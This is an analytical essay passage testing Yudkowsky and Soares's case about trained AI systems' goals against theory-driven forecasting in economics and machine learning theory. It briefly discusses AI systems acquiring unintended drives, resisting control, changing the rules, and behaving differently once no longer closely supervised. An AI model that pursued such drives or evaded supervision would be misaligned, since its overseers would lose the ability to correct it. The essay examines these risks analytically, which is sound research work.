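They are right that selection had much coarser control, and this considerably weakens the argument from human evolution. But adjusting every weight doesn't determine what a network will do outside its training. Suppose a network multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight, *w*₁ or *w*₂, and adds the results. In training, both inputs are always 2 and the right answer is always 6. Any two weights that add up to 3 give zero loss and zero gradient, so training doesn't favor any of these pairs over another. If the second input then changes to 0, a network with weights of 3 and 0 outputs 6, but one with weights of 0 and 3 outputs 0. Similarly, the simulated mouse's training allowed it to learn to head for either the cheese or the corner.

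The loss alone doesn't determine the outcome, but someone who also knows the starting weights and the update rule may be able to predict it without running the training. In the small network, if both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes them equally and always ends at 1.5 and 1.5.

A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares can also question the comparison with children. Children learn moral rules with the help of instincts that evolution gave them, such as wanting approval, and an AI system may have nothing equivalent. People also don't always absorb what their culture teaches. Medieval merchants grew up being told that charging interest was a sin, but some charged it anyway and disguised it as a fee for exchanging currency. Barnett and colleagues could answer that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which may supply some of what instinct gives a child.

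Human evolution is only one example of optimization producing an agent that plans. It shows that such an agent can have drives that differ from what the process favoured, but not how often this happens. Experiments on trained networks provide more direct evidence. Brown and Young's maze agents seem to have acquired drives nobody asked for, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but a simple model of the agents' training could predict many of their choices.

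## Theory-driven forecasts in economics and social science

When Ngo asked about successful predictions in economics, Yudkowsky pointed to the Apollo programme, but economists have better examples. Like biologists, they often assume that whatever they are studying does as well as it can by some measure. But people can change their plans the same day they hear about a new tax or railway, while fig wasps' rules for producing sons took many generations to evolve. Advanced AI systems would presumably adapt quickly, as people do.

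Many forecasts by economists have little to do with economic theory. A bank's economist may extend a trend or trust her own judgment, and we can then use her record to judge how well those methods work, but not whether people choose as the theory says.

### Commuters and a railway that hadn't opened

In the early 1970s, engineers were building an electric railway called BART around San Francisco. Planners usually forecast travel with "gravity models", in which the number of trips between two districts rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. As the economist Daniel McFadden later explained in Access Magazine, such models can hardly predict what happens when a city adds a new kind of transport. He proposed predicting individual travellers' choices instead. In *Economic Choices*, McFadden (2000) recalls that until the 1960s economists had used their theory mostly as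 a logical tool for thinking about markets.

McFadden assumed that each traveller picks the option with the highest utility, but that a researcher can measure only part of that utility, such as the time and cost of the trip. The rest varies from person to person. Under a convenient assumption about how it varies, the share of travellers who choose an option is

share = e^V ÷ (the sum of e^V for all the options)

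where V is the measured part of an option's utility and e is about 2.718. Suppose every minute of travel lowers V by 0.05 and every dollar lowers it by 0.5. A car trip of 30 minutes that costs $3 has a V of −3, and a bus trip of 60 minutes that costs $1 has a V of −3.5. The formula gives the car 62% of travellers and the bus 38%. A planned train would take 50 minutes and cost $2, so its V is also −3.5. Once it opens, the car should have about 45%, and the bus and train about 27% each. Nobody has ridden the train yet, but researchers can estimate the weights for time and money from people who already choose between cars and buses.

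McFadden's team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973, then reinterviewed the people from the larger 1973 survey in 1975, when the trains were running. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. McFadden's forecast was 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%. Another article in Access Magazine reports that BART expected 258,500 riders in 1975 but had 131,400.

McFadden admits that he was partly right for the wrong reasons. He overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. The second mistake can happen because, in the formula, the train takes the same proportion of passengers from the car as from the bus, as the example above shows, while a real train may attract bus passengers more easily. His errors partly cancelled, so the match to within a tenth of a percentage point was lucky. An error of one or two points would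 still have been far smaller than the official one. But the official forecast was easy to beat, since by McFadden's account it was based loosely on a gravity model and partly on enthusiasm for the railway.

### A trade-off that disappeared

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips showed that for almost a century British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Many economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment down for good if it accepted higher inflation. In the late 1960s Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps separately argued that this would work only for a while.

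They reasoned that workers and employers care about what wages will buy. Unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper for employers before workers notice that their pay buys less, so firms hire more people. Once everyone expects the inflation, workers ask for higher wages to make up for it, and the extra jobs disappear. A simple version of the theory is

inflation = expected inflation + *a* × (natural rate − unemployment)

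The natural rate is the level of unemployment at which inflation stays steady, and *a* is how strongly inflation responds when unemployment differs from that rate. Suppose the natural rate is 5%, *a* is 1, and people expect each year's inflation to match the previous year's. If they first expect 2% and the government holds unemployment at 4%, inflation will be 3% in the first year, 4% in the second and 12% in the tenth. If unemployment then goes back to 5%, inflation stays at 12%.

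In 1968 the United States had 3.6% unemployment and 4.2% inflation. In 1975 it had 8.5% unemployment and 9.1% inflation, although the old pattern implied that such high unemployment would bring inflation down. Friedman and Phelps had predicted that the pattern would not last, which contradicted what many of their colleagues believed.

Friedman and Phelps's prediction was less precise than McFadden's. Oil prices rose sharply in 1973 and 1974, which could have raised inflation and unemployment together even if Friedman and Phelps were wrong. And nobody can observe the natural rate of unemployment directly, so defenders of the theory can revise their estimates of it after the fact. Still, Friedman and Phelps started from a simple idea about what people want and predicted that a long-standing pattern would break, which it did within a decade.

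### Why patterns break when policy changes

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas turned this into a general warning, now called the *Lucas critique*. A pattern that economists find in past data may not hold after the government changes its policy, because people were responding to the old policy and will respond differently to the new one.

For example, suppose a day's parking costs $4, inspectors check 10% of cars, and the fine for not paying is $50. Not paying costs $5 on average, so nearly everyone pays. An official sees hardly any unpaid cars in years of records and decides the inspections waste money. If she halves them, not paying will cost only $2.50 on average, and drivers who work this out will stop paying. The records were accurate, but they showed only how drivers behave when inspectors check 10% of cars.

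Lucas wanted economists to build their models from things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences. McFadden's weights for time and money were meant to be stable in this way. But economists also have to describe preferences correctly, and McFadden says people pursue their own interests less consistently than simple theories suggest. For instance, they mind a parking charge more than an equal loss in their car's value as it ages.

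The Lucas critique supports part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case by giving a general reason to doubt that the methods that made language models easier to control will also work on systems able to resist. But the critique implies only that a pattern may break, not what will replace it. We can predict what the drivers will do because we know they would rather keep their $4. To predict an AI system's behavior in the same way, we would have to know what it wants.

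### Auctions and job matching

Economists can make stronger predictions when they write the rules themselves. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to you. Bidding $120 instead of $100 changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is between the two, and then you pay more than the painting is worth to you. Bidding $80 changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is between $80 and $100, and then you miss a bargain. So your best bid is $100, whatever you think the others will do.

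The theory doesn't guarantee the seller a high price. New Zealand sold radio licences by second-price auction in 1990, and one firm that had bid NZ$100,000 paid only NZ$6, the next-highest bid. In 1994 the United States government took economists' advice and sold licences together over many rounds, so that bidders could watch the prices and switch from one licence to another. The first sale raised $617 million for ten licences. The sale was a practical success but is weak evidence for the theory, since nobody knows what a different auction would have raised.

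The economist Alvin Roth found a better test in the systems that assign new doctors to hospitals. An assignment is *stable* if no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. If it isn't stable, some doctors and hospitals have a reason to make private deals, and the system may collapse. Roth had used this idea to explain why the American system lasted, and then looked at Britain, where different regions had tried different systems. Both of the stable systems he studied survived, while users abandoned four of the six unstable ones.

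That is what the theory implies, but eight cases is a small sample. If stability made no difference and four of the eight systems were going to survive anyway, both stable ones would be among the survivors 21% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is at most about 5. Roth and John Kagel later compared the two kinds of system in a laboratory, where they could control everything else, and the stable one did more to discourage early private deals.

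### Recessions

Professional forecasters have a much worse record with recessions. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014 with what happened. They counted any year in which a country's economy shrank as a recession, and found 153. The table gives the average private-sector forecast at two dates.

| | April of the year before | October of the same year |
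|---|---|---|
| Recessions forecast, out of 153 | 5 | 118 |
| False alarms, out of 1,153 other years | 8 | 33 |
| Likelihood ratio when forecasters predicted a recession | 4.7 | 27 |

Recession forecasts made in April of the year before were informative. Given such a forecast, the chance of a recession rose from 12% to 38%. But forecasters almost never made one. For years that turned out to be recessions, they initially forecast growth of about 3%, nearly six percentage points too high. The International Monetary Fund's own forecasts were no better. In a separate count reported by BNN Bloomberg (2019), the IMF had predicted fewer than a quarter of downturns since 1988, even by the spring of the year they happened.

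An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may lack information, or that they may lose more reputation by wrongly predicting a recession than they gain by correctly predicting one. Either way, the failure to predict recessions isn't much evidence against the theory of choice, which doesn't imply when a recession will start. The theory also gives a reason to expect recessions to be hard to predict, because if firms could see a recession coming next year, many would stop investing now.

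### Experts, families and social trends

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years testing people who comment on politics and economics for a living. According to a passage quoted by ayjay (2010), 284 people made 82,361 predictions. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that Tetlock gave them three possible outcomes, such as low, middling or high economic growth, and asked them to rate how likely each was.

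Tetlock called the experts who drew on many ideas foxes and those who relied on one big idea hedgehogs. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the worst hedgehogs' explained less than 7%. According to Cato Unbound, formal statistical models predicted better than both groups.

Yudkowsky sounds like a hedgehog because he relies on a few deep ideas. That is a reason for caution, but Tetlock compared styles of thinking and did not test whether any particular big idea was true. An astronomer who explained everything in the sky by gravity would also be a hedgehog, and most of her predictions would be accurate.

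*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict how individual lives would turn out. The teams received data on 4,242 American families, with almost 13,000 facts about each, from the child's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They were given these outcomes for half the families and had to predict them for the other half.

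Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions by

R² = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. The best teams scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. If guessing the mean gives a typical error of 0.70 grade points, predictions that score 0.2 reduce it only to about 0.63. A simple model using four facts about each family did almost as well as the best teams.

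Researchers had published more than 750 articles using data from this study, so they presumably thought they had learned something about these families. Salganik and colleagues suggest that the researchers may understand less than they think, that understanding may not require prediction, or that a fuller theory would explain why lives are hard to predict. The teams could use any method, and many chose machine learning, so the challenge tested how predictable the families were more than any theory about them.

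McFadden had an easier task because he was predicting a total. Suppose each of 1,000 commuters has a 6% chance of taking the train. The number who take it will usually be between 45 and 75, although nobody can say which commuters will. An error about one person often cancels an error about another. Someone predicting how a single powerful AI system will behave can't rely on errors canceling in this way.

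*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) came closer to comparing theory with data. In May 2020, 86 teams of social scientists received about three years of monthly figures on 12 subjects in the United States, including life satisfaction, support for the political parties and racial bias, and predicted the figures for each of the next 12 months. The organisers compared these forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and with three simple statistical methods: using the historical average, extending a straight-line trend, and assuming that each month's figure equals the last one plus a random change.

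The scientists beat all three statistical methods on only one of 12 subjects, and beat the public on four. In a second round six months later, 120 teams beat all three methods on five subjects. About half the teams used only theory or intuition, and they were not more accurate on any subject than the teams that used past data. Their confidence was also unrelated to their accuracy.

The first year of the pandemic was unusually hard to predict, and the study grouped forecasts based on theory with those based on intuition, so we can't tell how well theory alone would have done. But experts evidently can't count on their knowledge of a subject to forecast more accurately than a straight-line extrapolation.

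### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do have become a test of expert judgment. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, questioned 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions settled by 2025. In July of that year, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and the experts 8.6%. Both groups had also underestimated progress on three other AI tests.

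The forecasters also overestimated some technologies, such as hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to become much cheaper than it did. Across all the settled questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend.

People who already expected fast AI progress predicted it more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts of 421 people, half of whom thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table compares some of their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

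| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters did best on test scores, where they could extrapolate from past results, and much worse on revenue. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

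In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started regular surveys of a larger panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems. For 2030 the median was about 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. About a year after the panel report came out, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean endorsed the proof the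 next day.

The proof doesn't settle the survey question yet. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it counts a problem as solved, and Alpöge released 17 million lines of code without a paper. The superforecaster Dan Mayland had noticed the rule and gave a 2% chance for 2027, so he will probably score well for that date even though the proof already exists. He gave 40% for 2030. He thinks the same rule may have lowered other people's forecasts, so we can't tell how much of the low median came from doubts about AI.

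Wording also caused a problem for Murphy and colleagues, who reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had actually asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description. An expert could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose it without thinking that rapid progress had a 23% chance. The organisers revised their report after readers pointed this out, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

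The panel has since raised its forecasts, but AI is still advancing quickly relative to them. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 on the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

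These are failures of judgment, and they don't directly support any theory of what AI systems will want, since an optimist and a pessimist about AI's goals could both have expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. We also can't use the scores to decide whom to trust about the distant future, because in the 2022 tournament people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk.

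### What the successes had in common

McFadden could list his commuters' options, and he had data on trips people had made. Auction designers could choose the options themselves, so that a bidder's best move hardly depended on anything the bidder didn't know. None of the large failures had these advantages. A recession results from millions of decisions that no forecaster can list, made under rules that keep changing.

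Researchers can get some of the same advantages with today's AI systems. Brown and Young predicted their maze agents' choices much as McFadden predicted commuters', by adding up the values of each option's features. Developers also control a system's training, its permissions and how often they inspect its work. Language model training already resembles a second-price auction in one respect. The model is scored on the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, so it does best by reporting its actual estimate. Economists' successes are a good reason to try more such designs.

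These cases are a weaker reason to believe predictions about superintelligence, which would have options that nobody can list and might be able to change the rules. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this is the danger. An auction theorist would also stop trusting an auction if a bidder could rob the auction house, but she couldn't conclude that he would rob it unless she knew something about him.

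The best precedent for their argument is that of Friedman and Phelps, who also used a simple idea about agents to predict a change that the existing data didn't show. Friedman and Phelps could assume that workers care about what their pay will buy, because everyone had long experience of workers. With AI systems, researchers would have to discover such preferences by experiment, then check whether they stay the same when a system gains new abilities and is no longer closely supervised.

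## What machine learning theory predicted about neural networks

McFadden could forecast how many commuters would take a train much better than he could have forecast any one commuter's choice. Theorists who study how neural networks learn have also done best at predicting averages. But for decades most of them worked on the harder question of how badly a model could do on new data in the worst case.

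### A limit that rules nothing out

Suppose someone writes down a rule for telling cats from dogs before looking at any pictures, then tests it on *n* of them. Its error on those pictures should be close to its true error, for the same reason that a large opinion poll is usually close to the election result. The chance that the two differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²). Someone who tries *N* rules and keeps the best one has *N* chances to be misled, so the chance that any of the rules is off by more than ε is at most *N* times as large. To keep that chance below 5%, we have to allow for a gap of

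√(ln(40*N*) ÷ 2*n*)

With 50,000 pictures, this is 1.0 percentage points for 1,000 rules and only 1.6 for a billion.

A neural network chooses among far more rules than that, because each setting of its weights can be a different rule. The number of settings grows exponentially with the number of weights, so its logarithm grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Theorists replace the logarithm with a more general measure of a model's *capacity*. One such measure, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of examples for which the model could fit every possible set of labels. Leaving out constants and slowly growing terms, the result is

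gap between training and test error ≤ √(capacity ÷ number of examples)

This dimension typically grows with the number of weights (Favero, 2025, *The Physics of Data and Tasks*). If it equals the number of weights, the limit on the gap for a network with 1.65 million weights and 50,000 training images is √33, or about 5.7. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never be more than 1. The limit is therefore correct, but it would also hold for a network that had learned nothing.

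Strictly speaking, then, the theorem made no prediction about large networks. It puts an upper limit on the gap but doesn't estimate it, so it doesn't imply that a model with more weights than examples will *overfit*, meaning fit the accidents of its training data and do badly on anything new. Many people still took the formula as a warning that such models would overfit.

### Fitting random labels

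Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested a network of this size in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017). They trained it on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks. The network learned to label every training image correctly. Even without the usual precautions against overfitting, it labeled about 86% of new images correctly.

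They next gave every training image a random label and trained the same network in the same way. It again fitted all 50,000 images, which it could do only by memorizing them. On new images it was right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing.

This experiment exposed a problem with every limit that depends only on the network's capacity and the number of images, because such a limit has to hold for both random and true labels. The gap between training and test error was 14 percentage points with the true labels but 90 with random ones, so even the best limit of this type can't be lower than 90 points. A better measure of capacity therefore couldn't explain why the network did well on real photographs. The explanation has to involve the data, or what gradient descent does with them.

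### The second descent

Textbooks used to teach that as a model grows, its test error falls and then rises as overfitting sets in. Experiments in the late 2010s showed that the error often rises only until the model is just big enough to fit all its training data, then falls again as the model keeps growing. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern *double descent* in 2019.

Even ordinary linear regression produces it. Suppose a model with *p* adjustable numbers is fitted to 100 noisy examples, whose inputs are independent and follow bell curves. If the noise has a variance of 1, it adds an average error on new data of *p* ÷ (99 − *p*) when *p* is below 99, and 100 ÷ (*p* − 101) when *p* is above 101.

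| Adjustable numbers | Error due to noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

With about 100 adjustable numbers, there is essentially one way to fit all the examples, and it often requires enormous values to match the noise. With 1,000, there are infinitely many ways, and gradient descent started at zero finds the one with the smallest values. Noise causes some of the error, but a very large model of this type also misses part of the true pattern, so whether the second descent ends lower than the first depends on the data.

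By around 1990, physicists had calculated curves with this peak for simple learning models. Simon and colleagues credit that tradition with good theories of how simple models behave on average. So theorists predicted double descent long before anybody saw it in a deep network, but hardly anyone who trained large networks used their work.

### Newer measures of generalization

After the random-label experiment, many theorists looked for a quantity they could calculate from a network's trained weights. They hoped that a low value would indicate a network that generalizes well. One popular choice is the path norm. To calculate it, you multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output, square the products, add them up and take the square root. A network with two paths, one with weights 2 and 3 and the other with weights 1 and 4, has a path norm of √(36 + 16), or about 7.2.

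In October 2025, Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis examined such measures in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*. They trained a standard image network on small pictures of clothing, using training sets of different sizes. With one common version of gradient descent, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as they added pictures. With Adam, another common version, it was around 0.1 and did not move steadily in one direction. When they cut Adam's step size to a tenth, the path norm started above 100,000 and fell by a factor of 10,000 as the training set grew. Switching to Adam and changing its step size barely affected the network's error on new pictures.

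The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted every training picture, declining slowly under the first method but rising about a hundredfold under Adam. Another measure, which compares the size of the weights with how much random disturbance they can tolerate, was steadier. The network makes far more mistakes on the CIFAR-10 photographs than on handwritten digits or clothing, but this measure was nearly the same for all three.

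One measure passed most of their tests, and nobody has to train the network to calculate it. Let *P* be the probability that a network with random weights happens to label all *n* training examples correctly. Leaving out small terms, the limit on the error is

1 − *P*^(1/*n*)

If there are two possible labels and random networks are equally likely to produce any set of labels, *P* is 1 in 2^*n* and the limit is 50%, the error rate of a coin toss. If a random network has a 1 in 10^500 chance of fitting 10,000 real pictures, the limit is 11%. The limit can be much lower for real labels than for random ones because random networks tend to compute simple functions. As Zhang and Louis point out, this measure doesn't depend on how the network is trained, so it can't explain any benefit that comes from training, such as learning useful features.

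Andrew Gordon Wilson had argued earlier in 2025, in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different*, that researchers could explain both the random-label result and double descent with existing theory. They had been counting every rule equally. We can instead give each rule a share of the allowed 5% risk that depends on how briefly we can describe it, so that a rule that takes *k* bits to write down gets a share of 1 in 2^*k*. The gap is then at most

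√((*k* × ln 2 + ln 20) ÷ 2*n*)

If a network trained on 50,000 images can be compressed to 10,000 bits, the gap between its training and test error is at most 26 percentage points, however many weights it has. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels needs at least 166,000 bits, which puts the limit above 100 percentage points. The formula is therefore consistent with both the true-label and the random-label results of the 2017 experiment.

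Wilson seems right that the experiment didn't require new mathematics. But researchers have to train a network before they can find out how far it compresses, so this theory mostly explains good results after they have been observed. Zhang and Louis also report that the tightest limit based on compression fails their tests.

The wider record of these measures is also poor. In 2019 Yiding Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 of them on thousands of trained networks. Zhang and Louis cite this comparison and a later one as showing that no single measure explains generalization under every change to training. Judging learning theory only by its best measure overlooks these failures, just as judging Mendeleev only by his prediction of gallium overlooks his failed predictions.

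### Scaling laws

General theory also made learning from images look hopeless. Suppose only that similar inputs have similar answers. To predict the answer for a new image, we then need a training image close to it, and in a space with *d* dimensions the typical distance to the nearest of *P* examples shrinks only as *P*^(−1/*d*). A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. If the error shrinks in proportion to that distance, halving it would take 2^3,072 times as many photographs, a number with 925 digits. Because real networks succeed, Favero concludes that the data must have a great deal of structure beyond this assumption.

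In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured what actually happens with text. When data and computation weren't holding a model back, its loss followed

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ *N*)^0.076

where *N* is the number of weights. A model with ten times as many weights therefore has a loss about 16% lower. The exponent for the amount of text was 0.095, so halving the loss takes roughly 1,500 times as much text. That is a lot, but it is nothing like a number with 925 digits.

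Kaplan and colleagues fitted these exponents to measurements, and nobody derived them from theory. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law can summarize results without explaining their cause. One proposed explanation is that the exponent is about 4 divided by the number of dimensions the data actually occupy. An exponent of 0.076 would then imply about 53 dimensions. Simon and colleagues list this explanation among several candidates and note that the exponents may also depend on the network's design and the training method.

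A fitted formula can still make risky predictions about larger models. Kaplan and colleagues used theirs to advise developers with more computation to spend most of it on size. With 1,000 times as much, a developer should make the model about 155 times larger but train it on only 6.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They found that size and text should grow equally, by about 32 times each. One of their fits was

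loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 411 ÷ *D*^0.28

where *D* is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set became. To test their advice, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much computation as DeepMind had used for Gopher, a model four times its size.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
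|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss according to the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 60% | 67.5% |

Chinchilla did better, as Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted. In 2024, Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and Josh You redid the fit and found that the numbers published for Hoffmann's formula did not match the data well. Their corrected version gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for the other model, a smaller gap than the original formula gave.

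Hoffmann and colleagues thought the 2020 advice was wrong because Kaplan's team had not adjusted the step size to the length of each training run. Later researchers attributed more of the error to how the team had counted computation and tuned its small models. Either way, the Lucas critique applies here too, because a scaling law describes the results of a particular training method and can fail when engineers change the method. When they keep it fixed, the forecasts can be very accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

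### Settings that carry over to larger networks

Engineers can try hundreds of step sizes on a small network, but doing so on a large one is too expensive. Theorists first derived a rule for this problem, then tested it.

A neuron multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. At the start of training the weights are random, so many of the terms cancel, and the sum grows only as √*n*. Gradient descent then moves each weight in the direction that pushes the sum the same way, so these changes don't cancel. If each weight moves by η, the sum can change by about *n* × η. If an engineer makes the network 16 times as wide but keeps the same step size, each neuron's output changes about 16 times as much at every step, and training may become unstable.

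Adam moves each weight by roughly the step size, whatever the size of the gradient. In the middle layers of a network trained with Adam, the step size should be inversely proportional to the width. If 0.008 works best at a width of 256, then 0.0005 should work best at 4,096. Other layers need different rules, and theorists found all of these rules by asking which choices would let a network keep learning features as its width went to infinity.

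Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues tested the rules in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They tuned the settings of a language model with 40 million weights, then rescaled those settings for one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model once.

Some evidence supports the critic who thought engineers could have found this method by experiment. OpenAI had trained its largest GPT-3 model, which was 16 times as wide as the smallest, with a step size one tenth as large, and had done so without the theory. But the theory gives a separate rule for each type of layer, and engineers would have needed many expensive trials to find them all.

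The theory is less settled for networks that gain layers instead of width. Simon and colleagues describe two ways of taking the number of layers to infinity. The two lead real networks to different solutions, and the paper says it isn't yet clear which matters more. Theorists have also derived that, with Adam and similar methods, the step size should grow as the square root of the number of examples in each step, so it should double when the number of examples quadruples.

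### The edge of stability

A simple calculation shows how large a step gradient descent can take. Suppose a network has one weight *w* and the loss is ½*kw*², where *k* is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. The gradient is *kw*, so each step of size η multiplies *w* by 1 − η*k*. With η = 0.1 and *k* = 15, the factor is −0.5, and *w* goes from 1 to −0.5 to 0.25 as it settles towards the minimum at zero. With *k* = 25, the factor is −1.5, and *w* goes from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25 and never settles. The limit is at

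*k* = 2 ÷ η

which is 20 in this example.

A real network's loss has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest curvature determines whether training is stable. Theorists usually assumed that a well-chosen step size, η, would keep it below the limit of 2 ÷ η. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks using every training example in each step and measured the largest curvature. It rose to the limit and then stayed there or slightly above. According to the simple calculation, training should then have diverged, but the loss kept falling, with some ups and downs.

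Alex Damian and colleagues worked out in 2022 why it doesn't. The example can show this if a second weight *v* sets the curvature, making the loss ½*vw*². If *v* rises above 20, *w* swings more and more widely. But the gradient for *v* is ½*w*², so wide swings also push *v* down. When *w* reaches 2, a single step lowers *v* by 0.2. Soon *v* is below 20 again and the swings die out. In a real network, something else keeps pushing the curvature back up, so it hovers around the limit.

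Theorists therefore derived the value 2 ÷ η, but researchers learned only from measurements that the curvature rises to this value and stays there. The explanation of why it stays was developed to fit that discovery. Theorists have since used the explanation to make new predictions about the path the weights take, and Simon and colleagues report that these match experiments closely. No one has yet explained quantitatively why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

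In 2022, Cohen and colleagues extended the result to Adam. With Adam's usual settings, a similar calculation gives a limit of 38 ÷ η, with curvature measured in units that account for how Adam rescales each weight's step. They found that the curvature settles near this limit too. In everyday training, where each step uses only a small batch of examples, the curvature usually stays lower.

### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

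Scaling laws and curvature concern a whole network. Researchers also have theories about what individual neurons represent, and in late 2026 several researchers challenged the most widely accepted theory.

Early researchers found neurons that responded to things with no apparent connection, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. This is possible because a space with 1,000 dimensions has room for vastly more than 1,000 directions if they only need to be nearly at right angles, rather than exactly. The concepts would interfere with one another somewhat, and each neuron would help represent many unrelated concepts. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still described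 neurons this way. Researchers trained second networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including him, had misread the early examples. He now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). Counting positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs.

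Many neurons that appear to detect unrelated patterns seem to have started with one pattern and then come to detect related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think they were unrelated.

Cammarata also tested the two explanations against each other. If networks mix unrelated concepts because they run out of neurons, smaller networks should mix them more. He trained an image network at sizes spanning a 300-fold range, and the neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts instead. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for all cars where a larger one had several for different types. He calls his view a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

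In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic reached a similar result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining how a neuron affects a model's output as well as what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". This finding doesn't rule out a neuron contributing unrelated concepts at different times.

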